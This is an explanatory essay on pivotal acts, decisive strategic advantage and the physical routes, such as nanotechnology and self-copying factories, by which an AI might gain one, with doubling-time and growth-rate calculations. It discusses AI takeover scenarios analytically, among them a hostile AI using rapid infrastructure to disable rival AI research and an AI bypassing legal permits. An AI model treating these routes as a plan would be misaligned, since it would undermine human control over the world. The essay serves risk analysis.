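# Pivotal acts and the physical technologies that could give an AI a decisive advantage

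## What a pivotal act and a decisive advantage are

A pivotal act is an action that ensures, or comes close to ensuring, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turns out well for humanity. Writers on AI risk usually picture a small group carrying it out with the help of a powerful AI. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over every rival large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity, and "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

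A pivotal act and a decisive advantage both depend on what happens in the physical world. Even an AI that could design anything would need a way to build it. The standard proposal has been molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that would make products by placing molecules precisely. Whether other technologies could do the same job depends in large part on speed.

### Pivotal acts

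Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. It is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. A well-drafted law on self-driving cars may help a great many people without changing the far future, so it would not qualify. He also describes a pivotal act as one that upsets the current gameboard, meaning that it settles a win or drastically raises the probability of one.

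The word "positive" is newer than the rest of the definition. Until November 2021 the entry covered events that decided the outcome for good or bad, so an AI taking over the universe was a pivotal event too. Researchers had come to use "pivotal" only for good outcomes, and the older definition caused confusion. For example, a pivotal act looks much easier if destroying the world counts as one. Another contributor rewrote the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement. Bad events of the same size are now called "existential catastrophes", and the two kinds together are "astronomically significant events".

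Yudkowsky calls the definition guarded, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and has tried to prevent this. In particular, he expects someone to present a project as important for the fate of the world and, when a critic shows that it probably isn't, to reply that it is still indirectly relevant. His example is a researcher who takes money meant for AI safety and writes about robotic cars putting truck drivers out of work. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each of these claims may be true, but truckers' jobs are only one of many influences on economic growth, so losing them would have very little effect on the chance of an arms race.

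The same test applies to physical technology. If the only argument for a new kind of factory is that prosperity makes the world calmer, the factory is just one of many influences on the outcome and doesn't qualify as pivotal. Yudkowsky's list of events that fall short includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He notes that a cure for cancer would be welcome but would not resolve the alignment problem, and neither would the proof.

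Yudkowsky explains the threshold with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI systems, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, machines far more capable than any human. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. Cards are dealt until an ace turns up, so it makes no difference how many ordinary cards come first. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slows the dealing by 1% is not even astronomically significant. He used an earlier version of the analogy in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) to argue against building AIs with a deliberate ceiling on their abilities, since the dealing continues unless such systems can defeat or prevent AIs without a ceiling.

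The metaphor sets no threshold between a shift of one percentage point and a shift of eighty, and delay is an especially awkward case. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to using the term for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) by a few years or decades. Yet Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". So a temporary stop can count, and the definition doesn't rule out the often-discussed proposal to disable the world's AI chips. Whether a stop counts seems to depend on whether it is complete and lasts long enough for somebody to finish the remaining work.

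### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Yudkowsky's fullest example of a pivotal act uses nanotechnology. He imagines an AI that follows instructions and can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology, though its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in great detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The AI finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then scan fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

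At that rate, a simulated researcher does about 27 years of work in one calendar day and a century of work in under four days. Over a calendar year, the fifty would put in half a million researcher-years. Yudkowsky speaks only of decades or centuries of unrushed serial research. The word "serial" matters because hiring more people doesn't help much when each step has to wait for the one before.

None of this solves alignment, and the fifty might fail. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. Without the device, the same fifty people would have to hurry, because they would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. With it, they have practically unlimited time to check their work, and the best strategy for everyone concerned about the outcome changes drastically from one day to the next. The fifty also differ from the truckers in that they would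 be the only uploads (minds running as software) in the world, so their effect isn't diluted by a thousand similar contributions. In terms of the cards, Yudkowsky hopes for the move from 10% red to 90%.

The example assumes an AI that is already capable enough to build nanotechnology and safe enough to trust with a brain scanner, which is a good part of the problem the fifty researchers are supposed to solve. The example is more useful for showing where a physical technology fits into a pivotal act. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes nanotechnology only if it gives the operators a direct route to another item on the list, such as enhancing human intelligence or preventing hostile superintelligences. Even a factory that doubled in size every week would not qualify if its owners had no such route.

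### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the rest that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He separately asks whether the project would use that advantage to form a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy, or even a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

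Later definitions put more weight on how long the position lasts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the advantage as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that a state with such an advantage could turn international anarchy, in which no authority stands above the states, into hierarchy. The lead needn't begin with weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes countries or companies at the technological frontier turning a temporary lead into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. The research organisation RAND calls the economic version "decisive economic advantage".

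Whether a technology gives a decisive advantage also depends on the state of the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since whoever holds the advantage may have to be safe against existing and future attacks. An AI that destroyed civilisation and perished with it would have caused an existential catastrophe without holding a decisive advantage.

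An actor can have a decisive advantage, or something near it, without performing a pivotal act. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. He thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one. In theory, it could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear programme, as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured. In 1946 it tried a gentler approach, the Baruch Plan, which would have handed nuclear technology to an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, an arms race followed, and the United States lost its monopoly without having used it to remove the nuclear danger. The death and destruction a war would cause were a large part of the reason. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor might gain such a lead, quotes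 President Eisenhower balking at a preventive war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Some readers of Bostrom's book doubted that the atomic monopoly was decisive. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group, one commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities to atom bombs would probably not have crippled it. The group had a similar argument about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards also had smallpox and many local allies. This is a good reason not to credit Spanish technology alone, but it is a weaker objection to Bostrom's definition, which allows for "other advantages". Another commenter noted that an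 AI could find human allies too.

Bostrom expects the reasons for restraint to weigh less on a superintelligent AI than on a government. Conspirators have to worry about each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. An AI that acts as a single agent has no such problem. Better technology also makes a first strike less destructive, and a nation able to disarm all others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt, would be far more tempted to strike than Truman or Eisenhower was. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes the will to act in the definition, on the ground that a capability its owner would never use hardly counts. That is reasonable for predicting what a particular government will do, but Bostrom's separation of capability from will is more convenient for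 judging a technology, because a factory's capacity doesn't depend on what its owner is willing to do with it.

A pivotal act can also occur without domination. The first item on Yudkowsky's list is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than the smartest people today. If clinics in a dozen countries offered such a treatment, the odds of solving alignment might change drastically without anyone gaining control of anyone else. Domination also guarantees very little. Yudkowsky ranks a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of astronomical significance, and a hostile AI with a decisive advantage would use it to cause a catastrophe.

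### Rapid infrastructure and doubling time

In Bostrom's account, how quickly a project might pull ahead depends partly on whether its growth requires physical construction. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software might, in some scenarios, double its capability in seconds. Growth that depends on building new computers or manufacturing equipment would take longer, though perhaps still a very short time by the standards of today's economy. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports a related objection from critics of the idea of a decisive advantage, that a "wonderweapon" may require energy, physical experiments and other slow and costly inputs as well as intelligence.

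Yudkowsky answers the objection that a fast mind could affect the world only as fast as the human hands it gives orders to in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (draft of 31 August 2006), which Bostrom and Cirkovic later published as a chapter. He calculates that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as a human one, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. He replies that no law of nature makes physical operations as slow as human hands. He asks the reader to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. That civilisation would put all its creativity into finding the shortest path to faster arms.

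Yudkowsky thinks the AI would look for what he calls rapid infrastructure, meaning tools that can change the physical world quickly and in bulk. A fast robot arm in one laboratory would not qualify because it works on too small a scale, and the world's steel industry would not because it is too slow. The path he sketches to rapid infrastructure starts with proteins ordered from commercial laboratories and ends about a week later in molecular nanotechnology. He presents it as an invented example to show that a path is imaginable, so it is little evidence that this one would work. It does show why he thinks an AI would want to stop relying on ordinary laboratories, since a 72-hour order would seem to take more than 8,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours. Yudkowsky still treated the matter as open. *New report*, the announcement of his 2013 report on the economics of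 an intelligence explosion, lists among the report's topics whether sensing and manipulating technologies would be a bottleneck for faster thinkers, and how large a bottleneck they would be.

Rapid infrastructure also connects the two definitions, because it can turn a small lead into a decisive advantage that makes a pivotal act possible. In one of the 2008 chapter's scenarios, two AIs are almost level, and the first achieves nanotechnology six hours before the second. Six hours would normally be a negligible lead, but with rapid manipulators the first AI can potentially disable the second one's research before it succeeds, so the first to achieve nanotechnology wins. The result is a catastrophe if that AI is hostile, but if it is friendly and keeps hostile AIs from arising, the six-hour lead has allowed a pivotal act.

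Yudkowsky thinks nanotechnology fits the description because very small parts can repeat their movements very quickly, and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which the machines can copy themselves. He also allows for alternatives, writing of molecular nanotechnology "or some other form of rapid infrastructure" and saying of fast manipulators that "there may be other ways".

Copying turns a small start into a large scale. A machine that can copy itself becomes two, which become four, and so on for as long as materials and energy last. The time each step takes is the doubling time. The same chapter gives the real example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission set off on average 1.0006 further fissions, so the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings,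 which increased the intensity about 16,000 times. With an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. For machines, twenty doublings turn one into about a million, which takes twenty years if the doubling time is a year and twenty days if it is a day.

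## How to state a claim about a route so that it can be checked

Doubling arithmetic is so simple that it can make a vague claim look precise. Someone who says self-copying factories would let an AI overtake the world's industry in twenty weeks has picked a doubling time of one week, but hasn't said what the factories make, what the AI can do, or when the twenty weeks begin. A claim about a route, meaning a physical technology that might give someone a decisive advantage, needs all of these details before anyone can check it.

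In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that such gaps are common. They start with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they did all AI research. But the forecast about spacecraft also depends on the assumption that a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding the technology back. A nuclear weapon is presumably harder to develop than an axe, but people rarely try to estimate how hard any particular future technology would be to develop.

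### A three-step procedure

Denain and Ho propose that some researchers should do the following:

1. Pick one technology and define it concretely. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI: how many AI workers there are, how fast and how skilled they are, and what physical equipment they control.
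3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The definition determines what counts as success. For a self-copying factory, it has to specify whether the factory makes its own computer chips or buys them, because a factory that buys chips can grow only as fast as its suppliers deliver them.

For the second step, Denain and Ho suggest assuming that AIs can replace any remote worker and that each runs on a single H100, a common AI chip. Then 100,000 chips provide 100,000 workers, and if each works at ten times human speed, they do a million worker-years in a year. They still need robots or people for physical work such as pouring concrete, so the assumption about equipment may matter more than the number of chips.

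The analyst should then vary the assumptions. If an estimate barely changes when the AIs are assumed to be a hundred times faster, something other than thinking speed is the main limit. Denain and Ho know of only one public example of the kind of work they want, physicist Damon Binder's calculation of how fast a robot-built solar power system could double.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* supplies some questions for the definition to answer when the technology is a possible means of domination: who could use it (a state, a company or one person), what materials it needs, what others could do to counter it, and how long the actor must control the AI. A rogue employee might control the AI for a few hours and the leaders of a coup for a few days, so a route that takes three years is no use to either unless they can keep control for that long.

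Denain and Ho expect the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. They reply that a weaker AI can still set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones could too, whatever methods they used. But if the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, and the next question is which extra abilities would make the difference.

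### The record of exploratory engineering

Another objection is that people have already done this work. Denain and Ho reply that the closest existing work is exploratory engineering, which means designing a machine that nobody can build yet and checking the design against known physics. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for the interstellar probe, but they did not say what AIs would do the work.

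The term comes from K. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology. McCray (2015), in *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, traces the approach to Drexler's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the "Lightsail", a spacecraft that sunlight would push. Drexler made small pieces of the metal film in a laboratory to strengthen the case that the design would work. Conventional engineers want to build a specific thing fairly soon, whereas Drexler wanted to find out what was possible. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he describes rocket engineers in the early twentieth century. They didn't have the metalworking to build a large space vehicle, but they understood rocket physics and could estimate the strength and weight of a well-made aluminium structure, so they could be confident that multistage chemical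 rockets would reach orbit.

Rockets are also Denain and Ho's main example in answering critics who think the future is too uncertain for such exercises. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. To reach twice its exhaust speed, a rocket must start out about 7 times as heavy as it ends up, and to reach eight times, about 3,000 times as heavy. Exhaust speed is therefore critical, and Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would produce a fast enough exhaust for space travel while gunpowder would not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed using three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world, about 19 years before the first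 such satellite. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Wells knew that radium releases a great deal of energy as it decays, and he reasoned that a much faster release would make a terrible weapon, though he didn't know how to achieve it.

Denain and Ho admit they chose their cases to make the point, and that the record might look much worse if the failed attempts were visible too. Clarke's own record gives some idea of this. According to Project Syndicate's *The Dream of Space*, Clarke, Wernher von Braun and others predicted satellites, space telescopes and reusable shuttles. They also predicted human journeys to Venus and Mars, which no law of physics rules out but nobody has made.

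Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that space travel was possible, but nobody could have used it to predict that a rocket would first reach space in 1944. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that exploratory engineering in general shows what physics permits but very little about how soon people will achieve it. Denain and Ho partly concede this when they defend their proposal as easier than forecasting because it aims for a plausible path given enough resources, not a date. But their third step requires a time, as does any claim about a decisive advantage, because an advantage depends on getting there before others do. A commenter on Hanson's post found his slow timetable for nanotechnology reasonable if human minds do the work, but not if machine intelligence does much of it. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and the commenter would disappear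 if each stated the second step.

### The time budget

The time a route takes is the sum of five parts:

total time = design + experiments + first working unit + (number of doublings × doubling time) + use

"Use" means whatever turns a large stock of machines into an advantage, such as deploying them or persuading a rival to give way. In practice design and experiment alternate, but the sum is still a good check that no part is missing.

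Suppose human engineers would need ten years in total: four years for design, four for experiments, one to build the first unit, 40 weeks for doubling and 12 weeks for use. These figures are invented. An AI that designs a hundred times as fast would cut the design work to about two weeks and the total to about six years. If it also needed only a quarter of the time for experiments, the total would fall to about three years. Halving the doubling time would save only 20 weeks.

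Design is the part that fast thinking shortens most directly. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a shopping trip to show why speeding up one part of a task has a limited effect. A shopper spends two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, which is only 2.5 times as fast overall, and even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop.

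Yudkowsky and Soares think this analogy exaggerates the problem, because a good thinker can also reduce the need for experiments. Sometimes old observations already contain the answer. Many quick, unreliable tests run in parallel can replace a slow, reliable one, and an engineer who can't decide between two theories can sometimes build a device that works under either. Their example of people noticing and removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years, but it took thirteen, and improved methods did most of the mapping in the last two. The case supports both sides, since the new methods were very fast but the project ran for eleven years before they did most of the mapping.

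In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human institutions, and physical law. For example, if ten experiments each need three weeks of cell growth and each depends on the result of the one before, they take thirty weeks however fast the experimenter thinks. A laboratory with enough room could finish them in three weeks if they were independent. Amodei believes that many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent in this way. He also expects the limits to loosen over time, for example if an AI finds a way to learn from cell cultures what now takes animal experiments. Human institutions are a special case, because an AI that doesn't care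 about the law would go ahead without the permits it needs.

Someone has to make the parts for the first working unit with existing machines, and even a faster designer has to wait for castings to cool and deliveries to arrive. A better designer can shorten the wait by choosing parts that are quick to obtain.

Using a technology may be the hardest part to shorten if it involves other people. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AIs, like people, become good at most things only through practice in the real world, and that simulations can't replace this practice where the outcome depends on preferences nobody has yet revealed. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's war effort most. His argument is about how AIs acquire skills, and it is weaker for a furnace or a solar panel, whose behaviour engineers can calculate,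 than for a weapon that an enemy will try to defeat.

### Doublings and head starts

The number of doublings depends on how small the start is. If an actor begins with a fraction f of the stock it has to match, then after n doublings it has f × 2ⁿ, which equals the whole when

n = log₂(1/f)

A start at one part in a million needs about 20 doublings (n ≈ 20), which take 40 weeks at two weeks each. A start a thousand times larger, at one part in a thousand, needs ten. Building the larger first factory therefore saves ten years if the doubling time is a year but only ten days if it is a day, so a larger factory is rarely worth a long delay when doubling is fast.

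A second formula gives the value of a head start. Two actors acquire the same technology, begin with equal stocks and double them in the same time T, but one begins earlier by a time H. At time t after the leader's start, the leader's stock has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) and the follower's by 2^((t−H)/T). Dividing one by the other removes t:

leader's new stock ÷ follower's new stock = 2^(H/T)

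With a head start of six months, the results are as follows.

| Doubling time | Leader's new stock ÷ follower's | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.06 | 120 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 20 years |
| 1 month | 64 | 20 months |
| 1 week | 67 million | 20 weeks |

Drexler made the same argument in a passage Hanson quotes, saying that competitors usually reach a new technology years apart and that very fast scale-up could magnify the difference. In the table, a six-month head start becomes a tenfold lead only if the doubling time is under eight weeks. With a doubling time of one year, the same head start puts the leader only 40% ahead. Forethought, a research organisation, reports that Binder estimates a doubling time of roughly one year for an economy with free labour.

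Six months is a realistic head start in AI itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. On its tests of hacking ability, recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026, while Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. If a head start in machines were equally short and the machines doubled every month, the ratio would be 16 for four months and 128 for seven. But that head start could be longer if a rival with an equally good AI lacked the factories to build the first unit, or shorter if the rival saved years by taking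 apart a machine it had bought.

### Limits of the formulas

The head-start formula compares only new stocks and leaves out the industry that rivals already own. For example, suppose two powers have equal industries, and each starts the new technology at a millionth of the size of its old industry and doubles it every month. If one starts six months early, it has 64 times as much of the new machinery as its rival when the rival begins, but this is still less than a hundredth of one per cent of what either already owns. Twenty months after the leader starts, its new industry is as large as its old one, and its total is about twice the rival's. Its total does not reach about 33 times the rival's until month 26. The leader would need a doubling time of about nine days for its new industry to match its old one before the rival starts.

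Growth rates also change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that if two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger one pulls further ahead. A follower who copies the leader's designs may grow faster than the leader. If it doubled in half the leader's time, it would catch up after twice the head start, so a six-month lead would be gone a year after the leader began. If materials or energy run short, the leader slows down first and the follower catches up.

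Neither formula accounts for interference by rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports the argument that states have a strong reason to strike first, by cyberattack or by force, if they expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage. If a leader's factories need 20 months to match existing industry, its rivals have that long to notice, plus the time the leader spent on design and experiments.

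### Common errors

People often count only the doublings, so their claims give a doubling time and a final size but no date for the first working unit. Hanson thinks Drexler reasons this way about nanotechnology, expecting it to arrive suddenly because it would work quickly once it existed. He replies that jet planes can fly round the world very fast, but this hardly meant that the first nation with any industry could conquer the world.

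Others forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, and treat the result as a forecast of technology. Such a claim includes a growth rate but no specific machine. Denain and Ho ask whether a hundredfold rise in world GDP would mean that people had spread to the stars, or that AIs could make nanotechnology. The GDP figure doesn't settle either question. They add that real GDP growth could even slow during full automation and what anyone would call explosive growth.

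A claim may also rest on a single analogy. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast. But this is weak evidence that factories could, because a critic can cite something that multiplies more slowly, and neither side has a reason to prefer its own example. A quick check is to try a different analogy and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the claim needs a design and a doubling time calculated for that design.

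Finally, some people divide all the time humans would need by the AI's speed, as if intelligence could shorten every delay. Reed quotes Cotra's description of an extreme view on which AIs would need only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would take humans centuries. If one per cent of a century's work consisted of waits that nothing could shorten, the work would still take at least a year. The opposite mistake is to keep every wait in a human project's schedule, although an AI might run the tests in parallel or find the answer in old data.

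## How fast ordinary factories could copy themselves

The world's factories together already make every machine that a factory contains. But people have to run those machines, so extra factories are of little use without extra workers. If robots and AIs did all the work, factories could make the workers too, and industry's growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines.

Self-replicating manufacturing means a set of machines and factories that together can make all their own parts and so copy the whole set. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect many machines in a set of factories to make parts for one another until the whole set can reproduce itself. They think individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves. A robot arm might bolt a motor into another arm, for example, but the motor contains copper wire, magnets and steel bearings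 from other factories, which need furnaces, ore and electricity. The doubling time that matters is therefore the one for the whole network, including its mines and power stations.

### Closure

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study self-copying machines seriously, according to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it picks up parts one at a time, throws back those it doesn't need and joins the rest together. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies the tape into it and switches it on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine simply copies it. This answered sceptics who had argued that a self-copying machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description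 of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann later proved formally that a machine could copy itself in a simpler setting, a grid of identical cells that can each be in one of 29 states.

His imaginary machine had an endless supply of finished parts, which no real factory has. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply for itself. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 90 tons of its own copy and must buy the other 10. Ten doublings would add 1,023 factories and use more than 10,000 tons of bought parts, so the supplier's growth would limit how fast the factories could multiply. A factory that buys its chips would face this limit. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore treats nearly complete closure as the most critical requirement. The factory has to make every component of itself and every tool for making those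 components.

The NASA team met in the summer of 1980 and designed a factory that would start on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed". Robots would mine lunar soil, one section of the factory would extract metals and chemicals from it, another would make parts, and a third would assemble them. The team proposed to work up to this in four steps. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, then assemble other products too, then make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore and soil. The team expected each of the last two steps to be much harder than what came before, because every machine added to make parts has parts of its own.

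The study set its one-year copying time as a target rather than deriving it. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, assumes that the seed has about a million parts, averaging 100 grams each. To make them all in a year, a casting robot would have to prepare moulds for 100 parts every 52 minutes, or one every 30 seconds, which the team thought feasible. But proving closure would have required listing every part and showing that the factory could make it. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. Instead, they argued that the factory could make all the common kinds of part, such as bolts, springs and pipes. Microchips needed separate equipment, weighing about seven tons.

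Closure is easier to achieve with a larger set of factories, and the world economy lacks only a way to manufacture workers. A calculation for a whole economy therefore avoids most of the problem the NASA team faced. But its result doesn't apply to a single company or a hidden site, which would have to rebuild much of the supply chain or keep buying from it.

### The von Neumann growth rate

Von Neumann also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This maximum is now called the von Neumann growth rate. In a simple invented example, an economy has 100 machines, some in steel mills and the rest in machine shops. Each machine in a mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a shop makes two new machines a year and uses 5 tonnes of steel for each.

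With 50 machines in each industry, the mills make 500 tonnes of steel, which is exactly what the shops need to build 100 machines. If 10 old machines wear out each year, the stock grows at a rate of 0.9 a year. The new machines go straight to work and help to make more machines, so the stock doubles in about nine months:

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

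Any other division of the machines is slower. With 90 machines in the mills and 10 in the shops, the shops would at first build only 20 machines a year, and most of the steel would go unused. Making one industry more productive speeds up the economy's growth by a smaller percentage. If every mill machine made twice as much steel, the best division would put a third of the machines in the mills, and the economy would build 133 new machines a year instead of 100.

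For an economy with many industries, the same reasoning gives an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry and g is the growth rate. A records the goods that each industry uses up, D records the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B records the buildings and equipment that it needs per unit of yearly output. In words, everything the economy makes goes into current production, replacement or expansion. Only one value of g, the von Neumann growth rate, allows every industry to have a positive output.

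### What US industry could do without human workers

Damon Binder, of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this calculation to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter account of the work, says that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

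Binder's tables divide the economy into 398 sectors. He adds figures for the equipment each sector owns and how fast it wears out, then replaces all human labour with robots and computers. Every industry otherwise keeps the methods it used in 2017. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost without a break. Human labour for the same hours would cost about $260,000 a year at $30 an hour, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that one server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. That figure is much less certain because it depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates vary by a factor of 10,000.

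If factories run day and night, stopping only for maintenance and similar needs, the growth rate is 0.788 a year, and output doubles in 10 to 11 months. With factories' current operating hours, the rate is 0.56 and doubling takes 15 months. Binder finds similar rates for other rich countries. In an economy growing this fast, construction and machinery would make up more than a third of output, compared with about 6% of US output now, while robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%.

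If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and doubling takes 18 months. Binder writes in the shorter account that a tenfold cost increase would not significantly affect growth, but a fall of more than 40% is significant in a race between rivals.

Rapid growth would also force companies to mine poorer ores and drill deeper wells. If every kind of mining and drilling needed twice as much equipment per unit of output, the growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.695. If they needed five times as much, it would fall to 0.498. Oil and gas account for most of this drop. Copper is the most limiting of the bulk metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and Binder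 expects poorer metal ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a harder limit. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, which leaves roughly 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that building an economy twice the present size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and building one five times the size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them would severely damage the climate. At the costs projected for 2030, an economy that ran entirely on electricity would grow at about 0.50 a year with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, so it would double in about 17 or 18 months. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage won't power a grid through the night and the calculation leaves out new transmission lines and backup power.

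A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything, and the loss is larger when the economy is growing faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average wait is only about half the construction time, since builders don't use all the materials on the first day. Binder's summary assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. It adds the adjustments one at a time, with factories running day and night:

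| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and drilling need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The mining adjustment is also meant to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels, but 0.70 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that Binder calculates for an economy running on electricity. The 14-month doubling time therefore suits an economy that still burns gas and coal. The last row depends on a standard economic model of how much people choose to save, and Binder regards it as an illustration. A government preparing for war might consume much less, and the doubling time would then be closer to 14 months than to 26.

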